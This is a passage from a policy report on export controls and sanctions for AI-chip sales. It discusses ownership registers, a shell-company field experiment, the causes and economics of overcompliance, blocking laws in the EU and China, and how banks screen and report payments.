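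Britain's register is the most useful of the three to an ordinary seller. Since 2016, most British companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes or otherwise controls the company, and anyone can search the register for free. For years, nobody checked whether the people named were real. In November 2025 the registry, Companies House, began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities, with a year's transition for existing companies. Verification shows that the person named exists, but not that they are the true owner.

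None of these registers would normally include the trading company in Southeast Asia. Hong Kong and Singapore also require companies to record who controls them, but only officials can see those records.

A more basic problem, which wider coverage would not solve, is that registers are designed to name natural persons, while technology blacklists mostly name companies, universities and state bodies. Suppose the trading company did appear in an open register, and its entry named the founder of the listed computing firm. The founder is not on the Entity List, so the seller would find no match unless it already knew which companies the founder owned. If a state body or a university owned the trading company, there might be no natural person to name, and the entry might instead give a senior manager or record that nobody qualified, depending on the country.

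Registers also commonly leave out anyone who owns less than about 25% of a company, whereas OFAC and the Affiliates Rule add up listed stakes of any size. Three listed companies with 20% each would together own 60% of a customer, which is over the 50% threshold. If a different founder controlled each one, none of the founders would reach 25%, and the register might show no owners.

Registers are more helpful with the SDN List, which contains thousands of individuals. To apply a 50 percent rule to the Entity List, a seller needs to know every shareholder and their percentage stake for each company in the chain. Vendors such as WireScreen try to assemble this information from corporate records, whose quality limits the accuracy of the results.

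### Asking for an anonymous company

The agents who form companies for customers are the people best placed to record the true owner. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of whether these agents ask for identification. Between March 2011 and July 2012, the researchers emailed 1,639 company-formation firms in 176 countries, posing as consultants from eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. Each email asked for a company that would limit tax and liability and keep the owner's identity confidential, and asked which documents the agent needed. The researchers wrote 33 versions so that agents who compared emails would not recognise the test.

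They counted a reply as fully compliant with FATF standards if the agent asked for certified photo identification. An agent who wanted a photo document but no certification was partially compliant, and one who wanted no photo document at all was non-compliant. The overall results cover 2,280 emails. The comparison between groups of countries covers 2,161 of them:

| Share of emails sent (%) | All | OECD countries | Tax havens | Developing countries |
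|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 46.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 55.5 |
| No photo identification required | 8.9 | 13.1 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| No photo identification, or uncertified only | 25.5 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
| Certified photo identification required | 17.5 | 13.3 | 36.5 | 9.6 |

The remaining agents, about 10%, refused the business. Among those who replied at all, 48% asked for less than the standard requires.

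Agents in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, did worse than those in tax havens. They were almost three times as likely to require no photo identification, and little more than a third as likely to require a certified document. Allred and colleagues suggest that tax havens tightened up because outsiders had scrutinized them more. The countries that wrote the rules had not applied the same pressure at home. FATF's own grades for national compliance barely predicted what agents did. The best of the three grades that Allred and colleagues tested explained less than 4% of the variation.

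The researchers calculate that a criminal would need about four attempts to get an untraceable company. This includes agents who would accept an uncertified copy of a passport, which an applicant could forge. Counting only agents who asked for no photo document, the figure is about 11, which is still few enough to email in an afternoon.

The study probably understates the problem in one respect, because the researchers found most agents through internet searches, and agents who are harder to find may be less careful. Many of the agents who didn't reply to the first email probably had reasons other than caution, since fewer than 5% of them answered a harmless inquiry the researchers sent later. The emails also date from before Britain opened its register and before the European Union's reforms, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

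### Citing the law to the agents

The emails' wording also varied at random, as an experiment. Some mentioned only the request, some cited FATF's standards, some added that breaking them could bring legal penalties, and some appealed to both sides' wish to do the right thing as reputable businessmen. If agents broke the rules out of ignorance or because they expected no punishment, these additions should have made more of them ask for certified documents.

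Across the whole sample, 19.5% of agents who received the plain request asked for certified identification, compared with between 16% and 17% for each of the other versions. The differences were too small to rule out chance. In OECD countries, none of the versions changed agents' behaviour significantly.

Mentioning penalties backfired in tax havens. The share of agents who asked for certified identification fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, while the share who did not reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Allred and colleagues infer that agents who would otherwise have checked the customer's documents chose to ignore the email. The appeal to norms led more agents there to reply, but it also raised the share who refused outright from 5.7% to 14.5%.

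Other papers from the same research programme have similar findings, though they are not independent replications. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) reports on 1,264 firms in 182 countries. Mentioning penalties made firms less likely to reply or comply, while citing the standards alone had no significant effect. In a larger round of more than 3,500 emails, the researchers also posed as riskier customers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman) reports that hints of terrorism reduced offers of anonymous companies but also reduced the number of agents who asked for proper identification. Offering to pay extra also reduced compliance. The researchers later tried a similar approach on banks.

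An exporter may learn little about who owns a customer from its certificate of incorporation, even one issued in a rich country. The penalty results also suggest that the threat of a penalty can make careful firms withdraw from doubtful customers without making careless firms check. However, these results come from agents selling cheap companies to strangers by email, and a server maker with a $30 million order has much more reason to investigate.

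### Whether transparency reduces overcompliance

Better ownership data could reduce overcompliance by settling doubts about who owns a customer. Suppose the server maker reads in the news that a listed firm has invested in one of its customers, but cannot find out how much. Under the Affiliates Rule, it would have to stop the sale. If a register of shareholders showed a stake of 8% and no other listed owner, the server maker could go ahead without a licence. BIS could also settle the question by returning a licence application with a note that no licence was needed, but the customer would have to wait.

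The same data could increase overcompliance by exposing minority stakes. A seller that did not know about the 8% stake would have lawfully shipped the order. Once it knows, it has to decide whether 8% is "significant" and may find it easier to refuse.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger, but a hypothetical example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a seller now refuses 20 lawful customers because it cannot measure a listed party's stake in them, and a new register would clear 15 of them. If the register also revealed that listed parties held small stakes in 100 other customers, total refusals would fall only if the seller turned away fewer than 15 of those 100.

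The effect of ownership data also depends on whether the Affiliates Rule is in force. While the rule is suspended, a listed shareholder does not change a customer's own status under the Entity List, so for this list the data mainly gives sellers new reasons to ask questions or refuse. Some of those refusals would prevent real diversion. If the rule returns, sellers will have to establish the size of a listed stake anyway, and good data would resolve many more cases in the customer's favour. BIS could encourage this by setting a percentage below which a minority stake alone needs no further inquiry. Today's beneficial ownership registers probably do little to prevent or enable chip sales, because listed companies so rarely appear in them.

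## Why firms refuse more, or less, than the law requires

A server maker that finds that a listed firm owns 8% of a customer may lawfully sell to that customer, but no export rule requires it to. If it refuses, it overcomplies. Verdier distinguishes three forms of overcompliance, all of which occur in practice: applying a prohibition beyond its scope, refusing to deal with people who are not targets, and obeying foreign rules without a duty to.

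### Overcompliance in practice

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi lost business that no rule prohibited. Under an order of November 2020, the Trump administration banned Americans from trading the securities of companies it listed as linked to the Chinese military, including Xiaomi. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), a chapter by a lawyer who has advised multinationals on sanctions, reports that some companies also ended other business with the listed firms because they worried about their reputations or were unsure what the law meant. Xiaomi sued, and the Biden administration took it off the list.

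The same chapter describes two American payments companies that refuse people who are not sanctions targets. In their terms of service, one lists 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions, and the other excludes 42. Only seven of the places on each list were under US sanctions broad enough to forbid such services. Both companies exclude Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people where OFAC had listed three individuals and two entities. Economists at the New York Fed found that American technology suppliers have also dropped unlisted Chinese customers.

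Hong Kong's banks followed US sanctions rules that mostly did not bind them. After the United States sanctioned the city's chief executive, she lost her bank and credit card services and told local media that she was living on cash. Washington had threatened the banks with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with a listed party, but by November 2024 the Treasury had not named any bank under the law that authorised those sanctions.

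### Six causes

Verdier traces overcompliance to six causes, starting with legal uncertainty. Suppose an American equipment maker has a joint venture in Russia. The venture is a Russian company, so US sanctions do not stop it from selling to an SDN. But its chief executive is American and may not take part in such a sale. She could step aside, but OFAC might not believe that the head of a company had no role in its contracts. Several American companies avoided such questions by leaving Russia.

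Even a firm that reads the law correctly faces uncertainty about enforcement. Foreign banks used to strip the names of sanctioned parties from dollar payment messages before sending them through New York. The banks argued that their own staff had already checked the payments and that the American bank's filter would delay them needlessly. US authorities did not accept this argument, and many of the banks paid large fines. Verdier concludes that trading up to the legal limit can look like evasion and bring a heavier penalty.

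Firms also anticipate stricter rules. In late February 2022, US sanctions on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, covered only certain services. A company that cut the bank off completely then did not have to unwind contracts when the US government blocked the bank six weeks later. A chip seller now has a similar reason to drop an unlisted subsidiary of an Entity List firm, because the suspension of the Affiliates Rule is temporary.

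Jurisdiction is another source of doubt. Several governments' rules can apply to one sale, and a company usually follows the strictest. For example, a European company may give up business in Iran that its own government allows, because it fears American penalties.

Compliance costs can lead a firm to refuse a customer even when the law is clear. The firm may know that enough research would clear the customer but decide the customer isn't worth the expense. This may be why the payments companies exclude Ethiopia. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* suggests a simpler explanation for most such clauses: their drafters confuse a country under sanctions with one where only a few people are.

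The last cause is reputation, which may have little to do with the rules. The French sports retailer Decathlon at first stayed in Russia after the 2022 invasion. It reversed its decision after protesters stood outside its shops with photographs of Ukrainian victims.

Firms pass their caution on to other firms through contracts. Lenders often forbid a borrower to use a loan for any business involving a sanctioned party, even lawful business, and most borrowers have to accept this condition. A borrower may then refuse lawful customers for fear of losing its loan.

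### A decision rule for a single sale

Verdier suggests that a firm compares what a transaction would earn with the penalty it expects, discounted by the chance of enforcement. If that chance is split into two parts and the cost of checking is added, the firm should accept a sale only if:

margin > (chance the sale is unlawful × chance of detection × penalty) + cost of checking

Here is the rule applied to two sales, before any checking. All the figures are illustrative:

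| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $5,000 | $60 million |
| Chance the sale is unlawful | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance of detection | 30% | 10% |
| Penalty | $20 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty | $6,000 | $30 million |
| Decision | Refuse | Accept |

To maximise its expected profit, the seller refuses a small order from a customer who is almost certainly honest and fills a large one from a customer who is as likely as not to be a front. The first decision is overcompliance, and the second may break the law.

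The $600 million is the maximum civil fine for a $300 million order, twice the order's value. The $20 million is far above the usual maximum of $374,474 for a small export. If the seller feared only that fine, its expected penalty would be about $112 and it would accept the order. It refuses because a violation could also bring an investigation, the loss of its export privileges or the closure of its bank account. These losses are no smaller for a small order, so small customers are the easiest to turn away.

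Cheap checks could make the small order worth filling. Suppose research cut the chance that the sale is unlawful from 0.1% to 0.01%. The expected penalty would fall to $600, so the sale would be worth making if the research cost less than $4,400.

On the large order, by contrast, the seller gains nothing from checking. Without a check, it expects to make $30 million after penalties. A free and perfect check would clear the sale half the time, for a profit of $60 million. The other half of the time, it would show that the sale was unlawful, and the expected penalty of $60 million (10% of $600 million) would cancel out the margin. The average is still $30 million. A seller that knows it is breaking the law also risks prosecution. The regulations treat wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but that rule matters only if investigators discover the sale.

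Doubling the chance of detection to 20% would raise the expected penalty on the large order to $60 million and wipe out the gain. The House bill would have the same effect by setting the maximum fine at four times the value of the transaction.

The rule assumes that a firm is a single decision-maker that cares only about average profit. But a compliance officer who approves a bad sale may take the blame for it and gets little credit for a good one, while a salesperson on commission has the opposite incentive. The rule also fails to predict how banks behave, since they hardly responded to risk or reward in a later field experiment.

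### Why vague rules can push firms either way

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled a firm that does not know exactly what a court will require. They found that it may be either too careful or not careful enough. Their analysis is therefore less one-sided than Verdier suggests in citing their later paper, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986), among others, for the view that legal uncertainty generally makes firms overcomply.

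The Affiliates Rule can illustrate why. It treats a "significant" minority stake held by a listed party as a red flag, but BIS did not define "significant." Suppose a seller must choose the largest stake it will accept without further inquiry, and officials will decide later what the limit should have been. If the seller's limit was too high, the seller pays a penalty equal to all the harm its policy caused.

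Suppose also that the best limit for society is 25%, where the harm is $1 million. At that point, lowering the limit by one percentage point would cost the seller $100,000 in lost profit and prevent $100,000 of harm. It would save the seller money in two ways. Any penalty would be $100,000 smaller, which is worth $50,000 if there is an even chance of paying one. The seller would also become less likely to pay a penalty at all, and the value of that depends on how vague the standard is:

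| Where officials may set the limit | Fall in the chance of a penalty | Total saving | Profit lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 10 points, worth $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | The seller overcomplies |
| 15–35% | 5 points, worth $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | The seller stays at 25% |
| 5–45% | 2.5 points, worth $25,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 | The seller undercomplies |

In this example, every limit within the range is equally likely. A little extra caution makes the seller much safer if the standard is only slightly vague, so it refuses too many customers. If the standard is very vague, extra caution hardly changes the odds, so the seller takes more risk.

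Calfee and Craswell express this as a formula. At the best limit for society, the seller's gain from being slightly less careful is:

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

L is the total harm, and L′ is the harm added by slightly less care. F is the chance of a penalty, and F′ is how fast that chance rises as care falls. The seller undercomplies if the result is positive and overcomplies if it is negative.

The incentive to overcomply disappears if the penalty covers only the harm beyond the legal limit, because a firm just over the limit would pay almost nothing. Uncertainty could then lead only to undercompliance. But the maximum penalties for sanctions and export control violations depend on the value of the transaction, not on how far the seller exceeded the limit, so even a marginal violation can be expensive.

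Economists often recommend a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment, so a violation with a one-in-ten chance of punishment would carry a penalty of ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this penalty can be too high when firms have reason to overcomply, and that the best penalty may even be less than the harm. Larger fines might stop the $300 million order, but they could also make firms refuse more honest customers. Officials could avoid some of these refusals by concentrating inspections on large orders.

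Legal uncertainty can hurt firms even when it barely changes what they do. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) finds that uncertainty leaves firms worse off when larger violations bring a greater chance of enforcement or a heavier penalty. This helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and, as Baker and Raskolnikov note, will even accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity.

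### A survey of 610 firms

There is little systematic research on why firms overcomply. The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of External Pressure on Companies' Responses to Sanctions* (Stępień, Early and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a survey of 200 American, 210 German and 200 Polish companies in March and April 2023. All had 50 to 249 employees and worked mainly in trade, manufacturing, transport or agriculture. Most respondents to the online questionnaire were owners, chief executives or other senior managers.

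The survey asked whether each firm had felt pressure from the law, politicians, the public, customers or business partners over its business with Russia or Belarus. To measure overcompliance, it asked whether the firm had voluntarily limited this business or had withdrawn before sanctions required it. To measure undercompliance, it asked whether the firm continued to do business with Russia "despite sanctions" or tried to get around them.

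In a study by Stępień and colleagues, firms under more pressure reported both more overcompliance and more undercompliance, and the two links were about equally strong (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.80, respectively). The researchers had expected these firms to undercomply less. They suggest that cautious firms, by withdrawing, leave profitable openings for firms willing to take risks.

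They also expected pressure to matter more in the United States, where enforcement is tougher, but both links were stronger in Germany and Poland. Firms that sold to consumers did not differ significantly from those that sold to other businesses.

The survey cannot show that pressure caused either response. A company with a lot of Russian business is more likely to come under pressure, and it has more business to give up and more reason to evade the rules. The question about continuing business "despite sanctions" could also count lawful trade as undercompliance. Answers to different sets of questions were very closely correlated, so some respondents may simply have agreed with most statements. The sample was also too small to separate legal pressure from public pressure.

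Smaller companies may be more likely to abandon a market, because they cannot spread the cost of compliance over many sales. The survey covered only medium-sized firms, so it could not test this. Stępień and colleagues also cite work by Early and Peterson showing that large OFAC fines reduce trade with sanctioned countries. This fits the decision rule, but a fall in total trade does not show how much of the lost trade was lawful.

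### Is overcompliance what governments want?

Verdier argues that overcompliance is a rational response to uncertainty, and that governments have reasons to leave the uncertainty in place. Clear rules take work to write, and officials may think firms already do enough to preserve their most valuable lawful trade. Precise rules also show evaders what they can get away with. Verdier also suggests that vague rules create work for lawyers and consultants, and that agencies may respond to their interests. He concludes that it is hard to say whether firms currently overcomply too much from a policymaker's point of view.

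Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, calls overcompliance a "significant new danger to international law and human rights" in a 2022 report quoted in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*. She argues that it adds to the harm sanctions do to ordinary people. Critics say overcompliance keeps food and medicine out of countries such as Iran, Syria and Venezuela, even where the sanctions allow them.

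Verdier agrees that harm to innocent third parties is a good reason to act, because neither firms nor governments bear its full effects. But he points out that Douhan considers most unilateral sanctions illegal. Someone who rejects the sanctions will object to compliance as well as overcompliance, so the distinction between them matters mainly to people who accept the government's aims.

Two lawyers who do accept those aims, Smith (a former OFAC adviser) and Poplin, still argue in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”* (2023) that overcompliance weakens sanctions as a bargaining tool. A government that changes its behaviour expects trade to resume in return. If firms stay away after the sanctions end, the United States cannot deliver what it promised, and the next target has less reason to make a deal. They also warn that overcompliance gives other countries a reason to stop using the dollar, which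 would weaken future sanctions.

Verdier's defence is weaker for technology blacklists than for broad sanctions. He contrasts sanctions, which are meant to cause economic pain, with money laundering rules, under which blocking an innocent payment achieves nothing. The Entity List is closer to money laundering rules. It is meant to keep certain goods from certain users, and refusing servers to an honest company in Southeast Asia helps only if the company would have passed them on. Officials may still tolerate such refusals, because some of the rejected customers are fronts. But they have no reason to welcome the other half of the decision rule, under which firms accept large doubtful orders.

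### Guidance, licences and safe harbours

Smith and Poplin want OFAC to explain each new measure when it takes effect, and to send officials to meet firms and encourage lawful trade. Guidance makes a firm think a sale is less likely to be unlawful. They cite Russian food exports in 2022 as evidence that this can work. After the Treasury told banks and companies which transactions it allowed, wheat exports returned to near-normal levels and food prices fell. However, Ukraine resumed grain shipments that summer, so guidance was not the only possible cause of the lower prices.

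Guidance is less useful when firms fear that the policy will change. In May 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran had lifted many secondary sanctions, US Secretary of State John Kerry urged European banks to return to the country, but few did. American agencies had recently collected more than $15 billion from banks for violating sanctions on Iran and other countries, and some settlements barred the banks from taking on new high-risk business. Two years later, the United States left the deal and reimposed the sanctions.

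Smith and Poplin also favour comfort letters, in which officials assure a firm that a particular transaction is lawful and that they will not penalise the firm for it. Such a letter could remove most of the expected penalty on a sale. OFAC has been reluctant to issue them, although no statute prevents it from doing so. Answering every small seller would take more staff.

A general licence permits a whole category of transactions without an application. In December 2022 OFAC issued new ones for humanitarian work across its sanctions programmes. It also told banks that they could reasonably rely on the information they normally have. Verdier expects only a modest effect, because a bank will still refuse a permitted payment if checking it costs more than the bank would earn. He suggests that governments might subsidise the checks.

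A licence with complicated conditions can be another source of risk. The licence for selling medicine to Iran, for example, restricts who may export, how the buyer pays and when the goods must ship. In 2016 the American company PanAmerican Seed paid $4.32 million to settle a case over flower seeds sold to Iranian distributors. OFAC said the exports were probably eligible for a licence, but the company had not applied for one.

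A safe harbour would protect a firm from penalties if it met certain conditions. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* proposes one for food, medicine and humanitarian groups, under which OFAC would penalise only wilful violations. A chip seller could receive similar protection after making specified checks on a customer. Because the seller would no longer risk a penalty, it would accept the $5,000 order as long as the checks cost less than that.

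However, the same protection would cover the $300 million order. If the checks were superficial, the seller could complete them, learn nothing and ship without risk, even if there were a 50% chance that the buyer was a front. A safe harbour for AI chips would therefore need to require more evidence for larger orders, such as proof of where the servers are installed, and exclude any seller that ignored a red flag.

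### Laws that forbid obeying foreign sanctions

Some governments try to reduce overcompliance through blocking laws, which forbid firms to comply with certain foreign sanctions and so add a cost to refusing a customer. In the small-order example, the expected penalty for selling exceeds the margin by only $1,000, so a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit for more than $100,000 would be enough to make the seller accept.

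The European Union's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European firms to comply with specified American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The best-known case testing it is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*. In 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of the Iranian bank's German branch without giving a reason. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

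The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the EU's blocking statute applies even if no American authority has ordered the firm to act. A firm does not normally have to explain why it ends a contract. But if the evidence suggests that it is obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. A national court can annul the termination, but it must weigh the losses that annulment would cause the firm and consider whether the firm applied for an exemption.

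Verdier describes how the statute can backfire. A firm that fears American penalties may leave Iran or Cuba altogether and cite money laundering or reputational risks, a practice called "covert compliance". It then refuses more business than the American rules require, because following them closely would reveal its motive. The ruling makes such excuses harder to use when a firm cancels a contract, but a firm that turns away a new customer leaves less evidence.

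China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries that OFAC had put on the SDN List for allegedly buying Iranian oil. The order covers everyone in China, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the blocking rules aim to limit losses from overcompliance, and MLex's *China's first-ever blocking order targets spillover of US sanctions* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to curb the "chilling effect" on banks, insurers and trading partners.

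Four days earlier, OFAC had warned that foreign banks could face sanctions for handling the refineries' transactions, according to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*. A bank in China therefore risks American punishment for serving a refinery and Chinese punishment for refusing. Fortune (2026) reports that firms can ease this conflict by asking Beijing for an exemption if obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship, and that banks can do so by settling payments in yuan, which American officials find harder to see.

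The Chinese rules do not specify the size of the fines, so lawsuits may worry firms more. A 2021 law allows Chinese companies to sue those who harm them by implementing foreign sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two cases brought by Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company that is not under sanctions. In 2023 Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks to a Hong Kong oil trader, but the money never arrived. OFAC listed the trader in 2024, and the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Haiyue is suing the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the full amount plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending in July 2026.

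So far, China has used its blocking rules only against SDN designations, not the Entity List. The rules are designed mainly for cases where foreign sanctions disrupt trade between Chinese firms and third countries, so an American company's refusal to export chips to China is not an obvious target. But a chip company with a Chinese subsidiary has staff and assets that a court there could reach. In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, widened the government's powers with a regulation against foreign laws it considers overreaching. The European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the regulation's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to the South China Morning Post.

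A second April regulation could interfere with due diligence. Morrison Foerster reports that it lets officials act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while investigating supply chains or collecting information about them inside China. A seller that wants to know who owns a Chinese customer, or where the servers it sells will go, now has to consider whether it can legally ask. If it isn't sure, it may refuse the order and give a commercial reason.

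## Banks: blocked payments and abandoned customers

To buy the servers, the trading company in Southeast Asia has to send $30 million to California. Its local bank probably has no account with the seller's bank, so the money goes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them. For dollars, this is usually a large bank in New York.

### What a payment message contains

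The local bank debits the trading company's account and sends a message to its New York correspondent over SWIFT, the network that most banks use for cross-border payment orders. The correspondent takes $30 million out of the local bank's account and passes it to the seller's bank, which credits the seller. A small local bank may have to go through a larger regional bank first. Every bank along the way screens the names in the message, and any of them can hold the payment.

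In November 2025 SWIFT completed its move to a more detailed message format, ISO 20022. Even in this format, the New York bank learns little about the sale:

| What an export control official would want to know | What the message contains |
|---|---|
| Who pays and who receives the money | Names, account numbers and usually addresses |
| Whether the payer is acting for someone else | An optional field, which the payer can leave empty |
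| What the goods are | Sometimes a general purpose code, plus a short note that often gives only an invoice number |
| Whether the goods need a licence | Nothing |
| Where the goods are going and who will use them | Nothing |
| Who owns the payer | Nothing |

If the listed computing firm funds the purchase by sending the trading company yuan a week earlier, that transfer never passes through New York.

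A bank learns more about a trade when it finances it. Under a letter of credit, the bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents documents such as an invoice and a transport document, so its staff read a description of the goods and a delivery address. But *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) notes that most international trade runs on open account, where the buyer pays after the seller ships. The banks then handle only the payment.

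### How export control reached banks

For years General Prohibition Ten, the ban on knowingly financing or servicing an illegal export, mattered mainly to exporters and carriers. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published guidance for banks on how to avoid violating it.

BIS recommends that banks check customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and that they check their customers' customers where appropriate. It also recommends looking for companies that, according to trade data, have shipped to Russia the goods that Western governments most want to keep from its arms makers. If a customer appears on one of these lists and exports goods under US rules, BIS recommends that the bank ask the customer to certify that it has adequate controls.

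BIS accepts that banks usually can't judge a payment before it goes through, so it asks them to look for red flags afterwards. It names four that may be enough on their own to give a bank "knowledge" of a violation:

- The customer refuses to give details of end users, end use or ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A party shares premises with a company on the Entity List or the SDN List, or uses an address that BIS has marked as high-risk.
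- The payment was due to come from a country of concern, but at the last minute comes from another country or company.

A bank that cannot resolve one of these should stop dealing with the parties, BIS advises, or risk liability for their next transaction.

For cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, BIS also recommends that banks check for certain parties before the money moves, including those on the Denied Persons List, certain military-intelligence bodies and some of the parties on the Entity List. The Entity List parties to check for are companies marked with "footnote 4" (which BIS uses mainly for Chinese firms in advanced computing), Russian and Belarusian military buyers, and parties linked to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The bank has to check only the names it already has. If one matches, the bank should hold the payment until it finds out whether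 the export is lawful.

A New York bank following this advice would stop the payment if the listed computing firm carried footnote 4 and paid for the servers itself. If the unlisted trading company paid instead, the bank would find no match on the list. The shared-premises test might expose the trading company if it had an office in its parent's building, but the test would also flag every honest company that uses the same registration agent's address as a listed one.

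Returning a flagged payment is much easier for a correspondent bank than clearing it. BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists, so the bank needs a copy from the exporter. It may also need the exporter to explain whether the goods require a licence. Neither the buyer nor the seller is the New York bank's customer, so it has to question the local bank, which has to question the trading company. The New York bank earns only a small fee on the payment.

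The guidance is not a regulation, but the law firm Davis Polk concluded in *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* that it implied a significant expansion of banks' obligations. Some banks have since required exporters to supply information about their exports, according to *BIS Guidance*, a summary by the law firm MassPoint.

In May 2025 BIS went further and warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend AI chips in breach of US rules. It said that anyone who dealt in the chips without permission, including by financing them, therefore risked violating General Prohibition Ten. Banks can hardly screen for the chips, because payment messages seldom mention products. If the Affiliates Rule returns when its extended suspension ends in January 2027, banks will have a similar problem with subsidiaries that are not on any list.

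### Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

General Prohibition Ten also binds foreign banks, but American officials may struggle to prove what a bank in Dubai or Bishkek knew, or to collect a fine from it. But such a bank needs a correspondent bank for access to dollars, and secondary sanctions exploit this dependence.

In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114. It allows the Treasury to restrict a foreign bank's American correspondent accounts, or to put the bank on the SDN List, for handling significant transactions that involve Russia's military-industrial base. These include sales of certain electronics to Russia. The Treasury does not have to show that the bank knew what the payments were for. In June 2024 the Treasury broadened its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under the main Russian sanctions order. It first used the power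 against a bank in January 2025, when it sanctioned Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan.

A bank that can't see the goods and is liable even for violations it didn't know about has good reason to refuse all payments connected with Russia, including those for lawful goods. Bankers describe something like this in the trade finance magazine GTR. *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite* reports that banks in Eastern Europe and Central Asia fear the sanctions are speeding up their loss of correspondent banks. In *The new iron curtain*, a German banker says Uzbekistan's banks have to comply with the sanctions but cannot cut their links to Russia completely. These accounts come from people in the business and don't show how much of the lost trade was lawful.

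The order applies to Russia, not to the Entity List. A Malaysian bank that handles a payment for diverted AI chips could still violate General Prohibition Ten, but only if it knew about the diversion or avoided finding out.

### Reporting too much

An American bank must also file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, if it suspects a customer of a crime above a certain value. The threshold is $5,000 when the bank can identify a suspect. FinCEN asks banks to mark reports about export-control evasion with the key term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", or with a separate term if the case involves Russia or Belarus. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, so an honest customer has no chance to explain.

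In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how heavy penalties could make these reports useless. In Takáts's model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and decides which to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, but cannot verify how suspicious the bank was. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions it finds less and less suspicious.

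Suppose a bank handles 100 payments that each have a 50% chance of being criminal, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 100,000 with a 0.1% chance. On average, 200 of them are criminal. A report costs the bank $200 to prepare, and officials discover one in ten of the crimes that it fails to report. The bank will report a payment if:

chance of crime × 10% × fine > $200

The investigators have time to look into 100 reports and can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones:

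| Fine | Payments reported | Criminal payments among them | Criminal payments found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| $10 million | 101,100 | 200 | Fewer than 1 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every criminal payment, but investigators find almost none of them. A bank that reports everything also has no reason to study its customers first. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, with the $100,000 fine, a fee of $1,800 would cut the number of reports from 1,100 to 100.

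The example exaggerates the problem because investigators do not choose reports at random. They can search for a name or for FinCEN's key term, and a weak report may help if it mentions a company they are already looking for. Banks also reported only about 4% of the alerts their software produced, according to a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group.

Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, in *Dirty Money*, give a different reason for the volume of reports, which grew from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019. In their model, a strict reporting policy lowers a bank's risk of a fine but drives away risky customers and the fees they pay, so a bank that is short of profits chooses a lax policy. This might reduce the number of reports, because the bank reports less of what it sees, or increase it, because criminals move to the lax bank and give it more to report.

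The increase was larger in data on American counties. Banks filed more reports in counties where they faced more competition, were less profitable or had smaller capital reserves. Where local banking was one standard deviation more concentrated, and so less competitive, banks filed 11% to 16% fewer reports. To test whether profits were the cause, Gao and colleagues used the shale gas boom, which brought some banks a windfall of deposits. Those banks' branches in other states, far from the drilling, then filed fewer reports.

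They also tested whether banks file reports mainly to protect themselves. Banks associated with more reports were more likely to incur a money laundering violation later, which they argue should not happen if reports are mainly defensive. This is evidence against the extreme version of Takáts's argument, in which reports carry no information. It does not rule out a milder version, since a bank with many criminal customers also has the most reason to file defensively. They also had to infer the amount of crime and the strictness of each bank's policy, because nobody can observe either directly.

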